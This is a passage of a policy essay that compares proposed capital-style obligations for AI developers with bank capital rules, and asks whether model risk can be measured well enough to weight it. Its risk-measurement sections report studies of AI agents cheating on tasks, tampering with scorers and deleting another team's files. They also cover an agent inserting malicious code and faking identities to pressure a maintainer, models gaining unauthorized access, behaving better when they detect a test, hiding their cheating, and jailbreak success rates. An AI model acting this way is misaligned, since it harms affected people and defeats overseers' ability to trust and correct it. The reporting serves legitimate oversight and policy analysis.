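| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| **Total** | 1,680 | | | 588 |

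A model in the strictest tier needs 1,000 weighted hours, so the agent is 412 short. The institute could make up the difference in 412 hours with full access to the model, but would need 1,030 with its current limited access. The developer therefore has a reason to give outsiders more access. However, its own team could reach 1,000 weighted hours alone in about 3,300 hours, less than two years' work for one person. Mehta suggests discounting hours that repeat earlier tests, which would make this harder.

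The last measure is a robustness score between 0 and 1. It reflects how consistently the model refuses harmful requests, follows its rules and limits its use of tools, both under attack and during long tasks. The agent scores 0.62, below the required 0.75.

Because the agent is in the strictest tier and falls short on both testing and robustness, its developer must isolate it from most of the network and stop it from writing to the production system until an independent audit. The developer also may not give it more users or tools, and must have it independently evaluated before anyone reconsiders its tier. Mehta calls these requirements "buffers", but they consist of testing, time and restrictions, not money the developer has to hold.

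A government coordinator would collect the scores. For the United States, Mehta suggests splitting the job between the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, and the government's center for AI standards. Neither can force a developer to report AI incidents. The scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot, so at first a developer could legally ignore the restrictions.

### A weight that falls when rivals become more dangerous

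Mehta measures autonomy and reach against the most advanced system in the industry, so a model's score depends partly on what other companies build. Suppose one rival builds an agent with twice the autonomy of any before it, and another deploys a model twice as widely as any before it. The research agent has not changed, but both its factors halve:

| Cautious estimate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
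| Training compute | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Autonomy | 0.85 | 0.425 |
| Reach | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Weighted compute | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |

The agent leaves the strictest tier even though it can still do everything it could before. By contrast, a bank's loan to a borrower with a 0.54% chance of default does not get a lower risk weight when other borrowers become more likely to default.

The moving scale keeps the strictest rules on the leading systems, and Mehta presents it as an advantage for a scheme meant to monitor the whole industry. But it also weakens the Capability Surge Index, the measure Mehta proposes for detecting a race. The index is based mainly on how fast the leading developers' total weighted compute is growing, and Mehta would tighten the rules for everyone when it rises. If every developer doubled the autonomy of its models at the same time, each model would keep its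 old score, and total weighted compute would rise only if training compute did.

Two other inputs to the index, tests for dangerous capabilities and trends in benchmark scores, might still reveal the surge. A dangerous result on a capability test could also trigger tighter rules for a model immediately. But it would be simpler to measure autonomy and reach against a fixed reference system from a given date and allow scores above 1. The research agent would then still score 0.85, and the rival's new agent would score 2.

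### Is any of them a capital requirement?

A capital requirement compares the owners' stake in a bank with its risk-weighted assets. None of the three proposals compares a developer's own funding with the risk of its models:

| Proposal | What carries the weight | Who sets the weight | What the developer must have | What happens in a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue reserve | Token revenue | Independent alignment researchers | Money set aside | Investors mark down the company |
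| Christoph | Training compute | Independent evaluators and a regulator | Permits | Penalties that rise with each offense |
| Mehta | Compute, autonomy and reach | A government coordinator | Tests and restrictions | Nothing enforceable during the pilot |

The revenue reserve is called a capital rule, but its proposer describes bank capital as money placed at the central bank in case a risk goes wrong, which describes reserves. A developer could comply by borrowing $3 billion and putting it in the reserve, and its owners would have no more at stake than before. Bank capital rules exclude ordinary borrowing for this reason. To work like capital, the reserve would have to come from the owners, and victims would need a legal claim on it. Otherwise, it is closer to a levy on revenue that the developer pays in forgone returns.

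Of these proposals, Christoph's would limit training most firmly. A developer's permits and multiplier would limit its training much as a bank's capital and risk weights limit its lending. But banks can create more capital by keeping profits or selling shares, whereas the regulator would fix the total number of permits, so one developer could get more only if another had fewer. In this respect the permits are closer to reserves in the textbook money multiplier, where the central bank sets the total and refuses to add to it, a kind of rule that modern central banks have given up.

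Mehta's restrictions are like the conditions a supervisor imposes on a badly run bank. They can protect people from the model, but neither the restrictions nor Christoph's permits would provide compensation for anyone the model harmed.

All three still fit the broader idea of a capital-style obligation. Whether they would restrain a developer depends on how easily it could get more of what it must hold. A developer that can raise tens of billions of dollars would probably treat a $3.5 billion reserve as a cost of doing business. It could also outbid its rivals for permits, though the industry as a whole could not exceed the cap. Under Mehta's scheme, it could pay for more testing hours, but if the model's robustness score stayed at 0.62, the restrictions would remain until the developer made the model behave better.

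### Proposals with money behind them

Other proposals do set money aside for losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes catastrophe bonds for AI, modeled on those insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets. The developer pays them a yearly return. If an AI disaster meets the conditions in the contract, the money helps pay for the damage and the investors lose it.

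The developer's yearly payment depends on how much investors expect to lose. The article assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and adds four to six times that amount, because investors want extra for a risk they know little about:

Yearly payment = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10–14% of the money at stake

If five developers paid $10 million each, the $50 million total would support about $350–500 million of cover. An independent safety index would act as a kind of risk weight, raising payments for riskier developers and lowering them for safer ones. Regulators could also require a minimum amount of cover as a condition of a license.

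At this size, the bonds would hardly restrain anyone, since $10 million is only 0.1% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $10 billion. The whole fund would cover at most half of the $1 billion in property damage that counts as a catastrophe in California law. The article forecasts that the market will grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, with regulation as one possible reason. Unlike with bank capital, outside investors bear the loss, while the developer's owners risk only higher payments in future. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), such cover is also expensive, since investors must put up the full amount in advance, and it cannot replace setting standards, assessing risks and auditing.

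*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover, and insurers would set premiums using evidence such as training compute, safety evaluations and how widely a developer deploys its models. Insurers would reassess the risk when a developer undertook a large new training run or released model weights. They would lose money if they underestimated the risk. Weil prefers this to using auditors that developers choose and pay, who have the same reason to be lenient as credit-rating agencies had before 2008.

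This proposal would bring in a real capital requirement for the insurer, not the developer. Insurers must meet solvency rules, so their owners would have money at risk if the developer caused harm. Weil accepts that premiums would not reflect the worst catastrophes, which would bankrupt both the insurer and the developer, and wants direct public oversight of those risks.

Developers could also share responsibility for one another's losses. A proposal published by Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make the leading firms jointly liable for catastrophic damage that the responsible firm could not pay for, giving each a reason to monitor the others. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, by Dattani, Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist (2026), proposes a mutual insurer that would put the companies' own money at stake, enforce standards and review incidents. Bornstein and Bedi list a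 simpler option, in which a developer pays a deposit and gets it back with interest if its model causes no safety problems for a set period. The length of that period would matter a great deal, because some harms might appear only after the developer had its money back.

According to Gan, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes requiring developers to devote minimum shares of their compute to customers and to openly shared safety research, and to keep their risk below a monthly ceiling. A minimum share with no risk weight resembles a reserve requirement, whereas the ceiling depends directly on assessed risk.

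In Gan's model of a single laboratory, the effect of a safety compute requirement on capability research depends on where the compute comes from. The laboratory initially spends 50% of its compute on making models more capable, 5% on safety and 45% on customers. Suppose a rule raises the safety share to 15%. If the extra 10 percentage points come from the customer share, capability advances as fast as before. If they come from capability research, its share falls from 50% to 40%. In the baseline, the speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of its compute, so the speed falls to √(40 ÷ 50), or 89%, of its original level.

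A rule could therefore reduce risk without slowing development. In another of Gan's calculations, moving compute from serving customers to safety work, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Gan assumes the 75% figure and presents the results as a scenario rather than an estimate. A developer might also label capability research as safety research, and the two are hard to tell apart.

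Several other plans borrow from financial regulation but not from its capital rules. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, July 2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent body to vet models, similar to Finra, which polices American stockbrokers. In *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), Representative Pramila Jayapal proposes a charter that would put AI companies under the kind of constant oversight that national banks have. Companies that broke its terms would have to close.

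The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for American states that would make developers above a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations liable for catastrophic harm even if they had been careful. It would not make them hold funds or insurance in advance. A developer with $5 billion of assets that caused $50 billion of damage could pay for only a tenth of it. Such a developer is judgment-proof, meaning it has too little to lose to be deterred by the full cost of the harm.

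### Planned defenses against gaming

Since banks lowered their own risk estimates when this reduced their capital requirements, any scheme with risk weights needs some protection against the same behavior. In Mehta's proposal, which covers this in the most detail, evaluators would rate autonomy and reach using standard tables, developers would publish both their own score and the standard one, and outside auditors could check the figures, with penalties for serious misreporting.

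Mehta compares the standard tables to the output floor for banks. Such a floor works only if it is high enough. Suppose the tables gave the research agent a score of 6.4 × 10²⁵ and its developer calculated 3.15 × 10²⁵. A floor at the banks' level of 72.5% would set the score at 4.6 × 10²⁵, just below the strictest tier. To keep the agent in that tier, the regulator would have to set the floor at about 80% or use the standard score.

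Using the cautious end of each range is a better defense, because a developer that withholds information then faces stricter obligations. In the example, the developer could try to leave the strictest tier by showing that the agent has fewer tools than the evaluators feared. Minimum testing hours also stop a developer from reducing its obligations by not looking for problems.

Mehta would base requirements on figures from a recent period of weeks to a few quarters, so that a developer would gain little by improving its score for one day. Developers could still get around this by making the same adjustment regularly. The Federal Reserve also averaged banks' deposits over time, and banks responded by moving deposits out every weekend.

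Christoph relies on random audits and rising penalties to make compliance cheaper than evasion. In the earlier example, a developer that obtained a multiplier of 0.5 when it deserved 2 would save $150 million. If audits caught one such case in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $1.5 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. By comparison, the EU's maximum fine for breaking its rules on general-purpose models is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. Penalties that start low and rise with each offense may also fail to deter a developer that needs to cheat only once.

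Christoph also expects developers to split training runs into pieces below the permit threshold. Of the three proposals, the revenue reserve is the least protected against avoidance. Its proposer wants measurements that are hard to game and that independent researchers keep under review, but the simplest way to avoid the charge is to keep a model off the market, which better measurement would not prevent.

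### Where the comparison with banking fails

Mehta names several differences between banks and AI developers that the scheme cannot remove. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital, so a loss of 10 on loans has to appear somewhere else in the accounts, where an auditor can look for it. Measures of capability are not tied together in this way, so a developer could understate a model's autonomy by half without creating a discrepancy in any other figure.

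Investors and other banks also reprice a bank's shares and debts every day, which can warn a supervisor of a problem. Mehta sees no equivalent for the risk of an AI model. Catastrophe bonds might supply one, and their supporters suggest that a failure to sell them would be informative. But investors might refuse to buy because they could not understand the risk, and the price would then reveal little about its size.

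AI also changes faster than credit conditions. Credit booms build over years, while Mehta puts cycles in AI capability at weeks to quarters. If a supervisor needed six months to agree on a new weight, the developer could already have replaced the model under review.

Finally, no institution can stop an AI disaster in progress the way a central bank can stop a panic by lending to banks that have run short of cash. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that the American government prepare to cover catastrophic AI losses too large for private insurers. That would help victims and keep insurers in business, but it would not stop a model that is out of control.

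Mehta anticipates the objection that ratios and tiers could give false assurance where these conditions are missing, and replies that the scheme copies the function of bank rules, not their form. This reply is reasonable for part of that function, since stricter duties for riskier activities can work without a balance sheet. But capital requirements also ensure that owners lose money when things go wrong, and Mehta's scheme does not.

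The reply also depends on testing the measures in a pilot. The planned exercises would track how quickly people sort and pass on reports, whether they adopt fixes, how long a breach lasts and how well developers disclose it. This would test whether the reporting system works, but not the assumption behind the weights that a model with twice the weighted compute is twice as dangerous.

A reader of the revenue reserve proposal raised a more basic objection, arguing that banks have to hold capital because they pose direct financial risks, whereas people who worry about AI safety are more concerned about extinction and effects on livelihoods. The proposer agreed that the non-financial risks matter more, but replied that money is tangible and probably the only penalty policymakers can use.

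That answer is partly right. A charge can change a company's behavior even if the money could never make up for the harm, just as fines can change how people drive. A reserve of $2–3.5 billion could also pay for some of the smaller disasters that California's law covers, but it would cover almost none of the cost of the largest ones. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and $3.5 billion is about 0.02% of that.

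The objection weakens the case for any particular reserve size more than the case for having a reserve. A regulator can compare a bank's capital with its possible loan losses because both are in dollars. Nobody can similarly calculate whether 35% of revenue is enough for a risk of extinction, so regulators would have to set the rate by judging how much to discourage the activity. Restrictions like Mehta's avoid this problem because a regulator can cut a model off from production systems without estimating in dollars the harm it might do there.

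## Whether a model's risk can be measured well enough to weight it

All three risk-weighted proposals require someone to score how risky a model is. Banks and their regulators do this for loans, but they have much more evidence to base their scores on.

### What a bank can count

Suppose a bank lends to 10,000 similar companies and 100 of them default within a year. The bank estimates the probability of default at 1%. If the defaults were independent of one another, the true figure is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. The bank also knows how much it got back. If it recovered 60 of every 100 it had lent to the companies that defaulted, then:

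Expected loss = 1% × 40 = 0.4 for every 100 lent

The bank can check its estimate against the next year's defaults. If 250 companies default, either the estimate was too low or the economy was unusually bad, and a few more years of data will usually show which. Banks that use their own estimates need at least five years of data on defaults and at least seven on losses from company loans.

Part of a risk weight is still an assumption. Regulators want banks to have enough capital to cover the losses in a year so bad that it should come only once in a thousand years. Nobody has records that long, so the regulators' formula assumes how likely companies are to default together. But the formula starts from a default rate that the bank has observed, and the bank cannot lose more on a loan than it is owed.

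Capability tests measure what an AI model can do, and behavior tests measure what it does when it has the chance. Other evidence includes red-teaming results, incident reports and companies' own risk assessments. If this evidence only ranks models by risk, a regulator can charge a riskier model more than a safer one. To work out how much more, the regulator also needs the probability of harm and the size of the loss.

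### Rates of cheating

The security firm Gray Swan began publishing its test results model by model in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes this benchmark, in which testers run each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeat each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted 9,100 MB that another team was still using.

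OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These results separate the best models from the worst, but models with similar rates are harder to rank. The true rate for Opus 5.5 could be between 1.2% and 7.8%, so Google's Gemini 4 Neon, measured at 8.0%, may be no worse.

The ranking of models also depends on which hazard is measured. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A regulator who wanted a single weight for each model would have to decide how much cheating matters compared with vulnerability to these attacks.

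None of these percentages is a probability of harm. They apply to scenarios that Gray Swan chose, and a customer's tasks may offer more or fewer chances to cheat. The cheating rate also does not measure the size of any loss, because a harmless shortcut counts the same as deleting another team's files.

Red-teaming results have a similar problem. In Gray Swan's test of safeguards against chemical weapons, a single attack succeeds 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. But an attacker can try again:

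Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − success rate)^attempts

If 100 attempts were independent, the attacker would have a 76% chance of getting at least one answer from Astra and a 99.7% chance of getting one from Neon, but would still have to make the weapon. A weight proportional to the risk from one attempt would be four times as high for Neon as for Astra, but one proportional to the risk from 100 attempts would be only 1.3 times as high.

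### Incidents and what to divide them by

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked AI agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Some targeted real people or systems outside the simulation. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes the institute's account of the most serious case, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

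According to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate in that setting could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Red Sky Alliance reports a lower rate across all the models in the exercise, 10 of 122 runs, or 8%.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards. The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. The 21% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model would attack someone in ordinary use, but the incident showed that it could sustain a deception without being specifically prompted to.

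A developer can search far more runs than an outside tester, but it must then decide which ones to count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The company found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, and later found a fourth in transcripts it had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four cases and no others as serious.

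- First search: 3 ÷ 141,000 = 1 in 47,000
- Broad scan: 4 ÷ 481 million = 1 in 120 million

The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, although the models behaved the same way. Only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts showed signs of internet access, and in the rest a model had little chance to reach a real system. Banks do not have this difficulty, because every loan can default.

Reports from the public can't show how often a model fails, because they don't include how many times it was used. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts and rates 121 of them (3.4%) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. These complaints are the closest thing to a record of losses, but nobody has verified them, and a widely used model will attract more of them than a less safe model that few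 people use.

### Risk graded in words

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) grades many of its conclusions in words such as "low" and "very unlikely". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. The company also revised its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its safeguards that it had not noticed earlier.

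To turn these grades into weights, a regulator would need to assign each one a number. If "very low" were 0.5 and "low" were 1, Anthropic would have doubled its own obligation when it changed its grade from "very low" to "low". The company might be less willing to raise its grade if doing so cost money. German banks' default estimates, similarly, became too low once they affected how much capital the banks had to hold.

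Outside reviewers do not always agree with the company's grade. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February edition did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A grade is a weak basis for a weight if a dangerous model could get the same grade as a safe one.

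Capability can also be hard to measure. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a rule increased the weights at that threshold, the developer's obligation would depend on whether Anthropic or METR was right.

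### Catastrophes with no record

Suppose that developers have had 100 advanced models in use for a year each without a catastrophe. A statistical rule of thumb gives the highest yearly rate that is consistent with this record, at 95% confidence:

Highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of model-years = 3 ÷ 100 = 3%

A model's true annual chance of causing a catastrophe could be 3% or one in a million. If a catastrophe costs $100 billion, the expected loss per model is $3 billion a year at 3% and $100,000 at one in a million. A regulator would have to choose a figure from that range mostly by judgment. Even the 3% upper limit holds only if next year's models resemble the last hundred, and Anthropic's risk report lists sudden changes in capability and behavior with scale among its limitations.

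More tests of ordinary misbehavior help measure a model's risk of catastrophe only if someone can show how the two are related. A model that cheats on 10% of coding tasks might be ten times as likely to cause a disaster as one that cheats on 1%, or no more likely. A bank, by contrast, can check whether late loan payments predict defaults, because it sees many of both.

### The same model in another setting

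Even for ordinary misbehavior, a small change to a test can change the result a lot. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. The models cheated 33.0% of the time under the standard instructions and 8.5% of the time under the strictest, which listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant failure. Four models, however, cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt.

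NIST, the US government's standards agency, had earlier found cheating in only 0.3% of its logs from the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. The two studies used different sets of models and counted different things. NIST warned against treating its figures as an "absolute claim about the behavior of any model", since its review tool could miss cases.

A model's risk can also depend on what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. When the agents worked in teams and the shared record of submissions was still empty, 33% cheated. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had not. A risk weight based on tests of a single agent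 could therefore be far too low for a developer that runs thousands of them together.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. When AISI replayed its July scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), newer Claude models attacked less often and more often stated that the scenario was a test. Their lower attack rate might mean that they behave better in general, or only when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

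AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that models did not reliably report their own cheating when asked afterwards, and that their written reasoning often didn't mention it. The institute used an automated monitor to detect cheating, and treats the rates it found as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. A regulator should therefore be quicker to raise a weight after a bad result than to lower it after a good one, provided the bad result came from realistic conditions.

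### What auditors could repair

An independent auditor cannot create a record of catastrophes but can check much of what goes into a score. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose giving auditors secure access to models' internals, training processes, compute allocation, governance records and staff. They describe four levels of assurance:

| Level | What it offers | Status |
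|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Recommended for all leading models |
| 2 | More non-public information and a view of the whole company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

At the second level, auditors might have found the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's safeguards sooner. They could also choose the test conditions, so that a developer could not pick the instructions that made its model look safest. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A model's risk weight would also have to lapse then, whereas a bank can usually wait for a borrower's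 next accounts before reassessing the risk.

METR's recent work shows the benefits and limits of better access. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could veto publication, though it made no redactions. The evaluators saw much more for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A regulator could demand to see all the evidence but would still have to interpret it.

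In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has close social ties to AI companies, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The last objection is the most serious for a system of weights, because a bank supervisor can order a bank to raise more capital even if the bank disputes the assessment. Brundage and colleagues would address part of the problem by having a body oversee auditors under government-approved standards, and by paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

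### Fixed categories, as in 1988

Regulators could set risk weights without exact probabilities. The first Basel standard, agreed in 1988, sorted most bank assets into a few categories. Loans to the governments of OECD countries, which are mostly rich, had a weight of 0%, loans to those countries' banks 20%, home mortgages 50% and company loans 100%. The negotiators chose these round numbers without calculating them from default records. Large banks in the main participating countries nevertheless raised their average capital ratio from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996.

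Regulators still use fixed rules where data are scarce. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed to stop banks from using their own models to estimate losses from fraud, lawsuits and failed systems, and replaced the models with a formula based on a bank's income and past losses. Those losses resemble AI accidents more than loan defaults do.

But crude categories can be badly wrong. When South Korea joined the OECD in December 1996, the weight on a dollar loan to its government fell from 100% to 0%. A year later the country needed an international rescue. Banks could also choose to lend to the riskiest companies within the 100% category.

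Banks could tolerate errors in risk weights partly because they had thousands of loans, so a wrong weight on one hardly affected the total. A leading AI developer has only a few advanced models, so one wrong weight could determine most of its obligation. Current tests are good enough to put a model that cheats in 63% of runs in a different category from one that cheats in 1%, but not to establish that the first should carry nearly 80 times the weight.

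### Three weights for two models

Suppose two developers each train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and a regulator requires them to hold $200 million multiplied by a weight. The weight comes from an invented three-step scale:

| Cheating rate in tests | Weight | Obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 0.5 | $100 million |
| 5–20% | 1 | $200 million |
| Above 20% | 2 | $400 million |

Model A cheats in 4% of test runs and model B in 30%. A rule based on compute alone would treat them the same, but under this scale B's developer has to hold four times as much as A's. AISI found no clear link between models' capability and how often they tried to cheat, so a regulator could not expect to detect this difference from compute.

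Measurement error barely matters for B, whose obligation is the same at 22% as at 50%, but it matters much more for A. Suppose A's true rate is 6%, which puts it in the middle category, and the test consists of 125 independent runs. A scores below 5% if it cheats in six runs or fewer, which happens 37% of the time. Its developer then holds $100 million instead of $200 million. If the developer may take the test three times and submit the best result, the chance of qualifying for the lower amount rises to 75%.

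A test with 10,000 runs would almost eliminate that error, but not error caused by the test conditions. If stricter instructions reduced B's cheating rate from 30% to 8%, similar to the average drop that Kouremetis found, its developer's obligation would halve to $200 million. That reduction would be reasonable only if the developer also used those instructions wherever it ran the model, including internally.

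The regulator could ban repeat tests and use the upper end of the plausible range instead of the measured cheating rate. A model with the same result as Claude Opus 5.5, 4.1% with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%, would then be in the middle category. If the model's true rate is below 5%, its developer could save $100 million by paying for enough extra runs to bring the upper end below that level.

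## Whether firms made to hold money against harm take less risk

A developer that has to put $200 million at stake before running a risky model might make the model safer, or it might treat the money as a cost and carry on as before. Economists have studied the same choice in oil drilling, nuclear power and other industries where a company can cause far more damage than it can pay for.

### Assets of 10 and harm of 100

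Suppose a firm has assets of 10, and its work has a 1% chance each year of causing harm of 100. The expected harm is 1 a year. But the firm cannot lose more than it owns, so it considers only its own expected loss, which is 1% × 10 = 0.1. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a firm may take up an activity that does more harm than good, and may then take too little care.

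For example, a safety measure might cost 0.3 a year and halve the chance of an accident to 0.5%. It prevents expected harm of 0.5, so it is worth buying. But it saves the firm only 0.5% × 10 = 0.05, so the firm doesn't buy it. Only a firm with assets of more than 60 would.

This assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes proper care pays nothing. The measure would then remove the firm's whole 1% risk of having to pay, instead of half of it, so any firm with assets above 30 would buy it. But a careful firm would not pay for the accidents that still happen, so it could take up too many risky activities.

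### Minimum assets or compulsory insurance

One remedy is to allow only firms with a minimum amount of assets to do the activity. In the example, a minimum just above 60 would ensure that every remaining firm bought the safety measure. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that the best minimum is always lower than the possible harm, because each increase also excludes some firms whose work is worth more than the harm it is expected to cause. A firm with assets of 10 would have to stop even if its work were worth 5 a year, five times the expected harm.

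The other remedy is compulsory insurance. If the firm with assets of 10 buys cover for the other 90, it bears the full expected harm, partly through its own assets and partly through its premium. The effect on safety depends on whether the insurer can see how careful the firm is:

| Firm's assets | Insurance | Yearly saving from the safety measure | Buys it for 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 0.05 | No |
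| 80 | None | 0.40 | Yes |
| 10 | Covers the other 90; insurer can see care | 0.50 | Yes |
| 80 | Covers all 100; insurer cannot see care | 0 | No |

In the third row, the insurer cuts the premium when the firm buys the measure. In the last row, the premium is the same either way and the insurer pays for any accident, so a firm that was careful before it was insured no longer is. Even partial cover can reduce care. In one of Shavell's examples, a person with assets of 50 spends 2.49 on care because it reduces the expected loss by 2.50. After paying about 3.7 for compulsory insurance, the person has only about 46 left to lose, and the same care now costs more than it saves them.

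Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance is better than a minimum asset rule if insurers can see how careful a firm is, and that otherwise either may be better. Insurance also excludes fewer firms, since a firm needs only enough to pay the premium and may be able to borrow that against future profits. Neither rule helps much when the victims are the firm's own customers, who can refuse to buy a product they know is dangerous.

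In his 2005 model, Shavell assumes that care makes accidents less likely but no smaller. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, assume that care reduces only the size of accidents, and find that a complete ban on people who could not pay for the harm can be best. AI developers can reduce both the likelihood and the size of accidents, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests and by limiting the systems it can reach.

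### Texas makes oil producers post bonds

When an oil company goes out of business without plugging its wells, the state may have to plug them. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to post a bond or similar guarantee. The requirement took effect in March 2002, but each firm had to comply only when it next renewed its yearly license. The state regulator assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose a later one. For a year, some firms needed bonds while similar firms did not yet.

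A bond of this kind combines features of both remedies. According to AssuredPartners' *What New Mexico's Plugging and Abandonment Bonding Proposal Could Mean for Operators*, an insurance broker's guide, the company issuing the bond pays the state if the producer doesn't clean up, then claims the money back from the producer. The issuer usually charges 2.5–3.5% of the bond's value a year and asks for collateral worth 50–100% of it. A $50,000 bond would cost $1,250 to $1,750 a year and require at least $25,000 in collateral. The producer still has its own money at stake, and the issuer has a reason to check that the producer can pay.

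Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the Texas law to measure what happens when firms can no longer escape so much of their liability through bankruptcy. The online appendix to Boomhower's article gives these figures:

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of firms leaving the industry in a year | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Largest fifth of firms leaving in a year | 7.0% | 7.1% |
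| Abandoned wells per lease, among firms leaving | 0.08 | 0.025 |
| Abandoned wells left by departing firms each month | 16 | 3 |

(The figures for firms leaving compare the year before the rule with the year it came in. Those for wells compare longer periods before and after.)

The smallest 80% of firms also cut their output by about 5% when they became bonded. Much of the industry's production moved to other owners instead of stopping. Among the smallest 60% of firms, 15.6% of leases changed hands in the year the rule took effect, compared with 9.0% in the years on either side. New operators were especially likely to take over good leases. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower suggests that its environmental costs may have exceeded its benefits.

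Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter, and blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) per active drilling rig fell by 69%. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Risky business* (2019), violations fell among small producers but hardly changed among large ones. The judgment-proof argument predicts this, because large producers already had more to lose.

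The evidence on exits is stronger than the evidence on safety. Exits rose as firms reached their renewal dates, and did not rise in the same way in neighboring Louisiana. For blowouts, Boomhower could only compare statewide totals before and after the law passed. The estimated fall is 69%, or 51% with Louisiana as a comparison. Texas changed other rules at the time, but those changes were mostly procedural and are unlikely to explain a fall of either size.

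Part of the improvement came from the firms with the worst environmental records leaving the industry, rather than from firms reforming. That worked because larger, safer companies were ready to take over their wells. It would not work the same way for AI if the richest developers owned the most dangerous models. The Texas firms were also tiny by comparison, with four-fifths of them having revenue below about $1 million a year.

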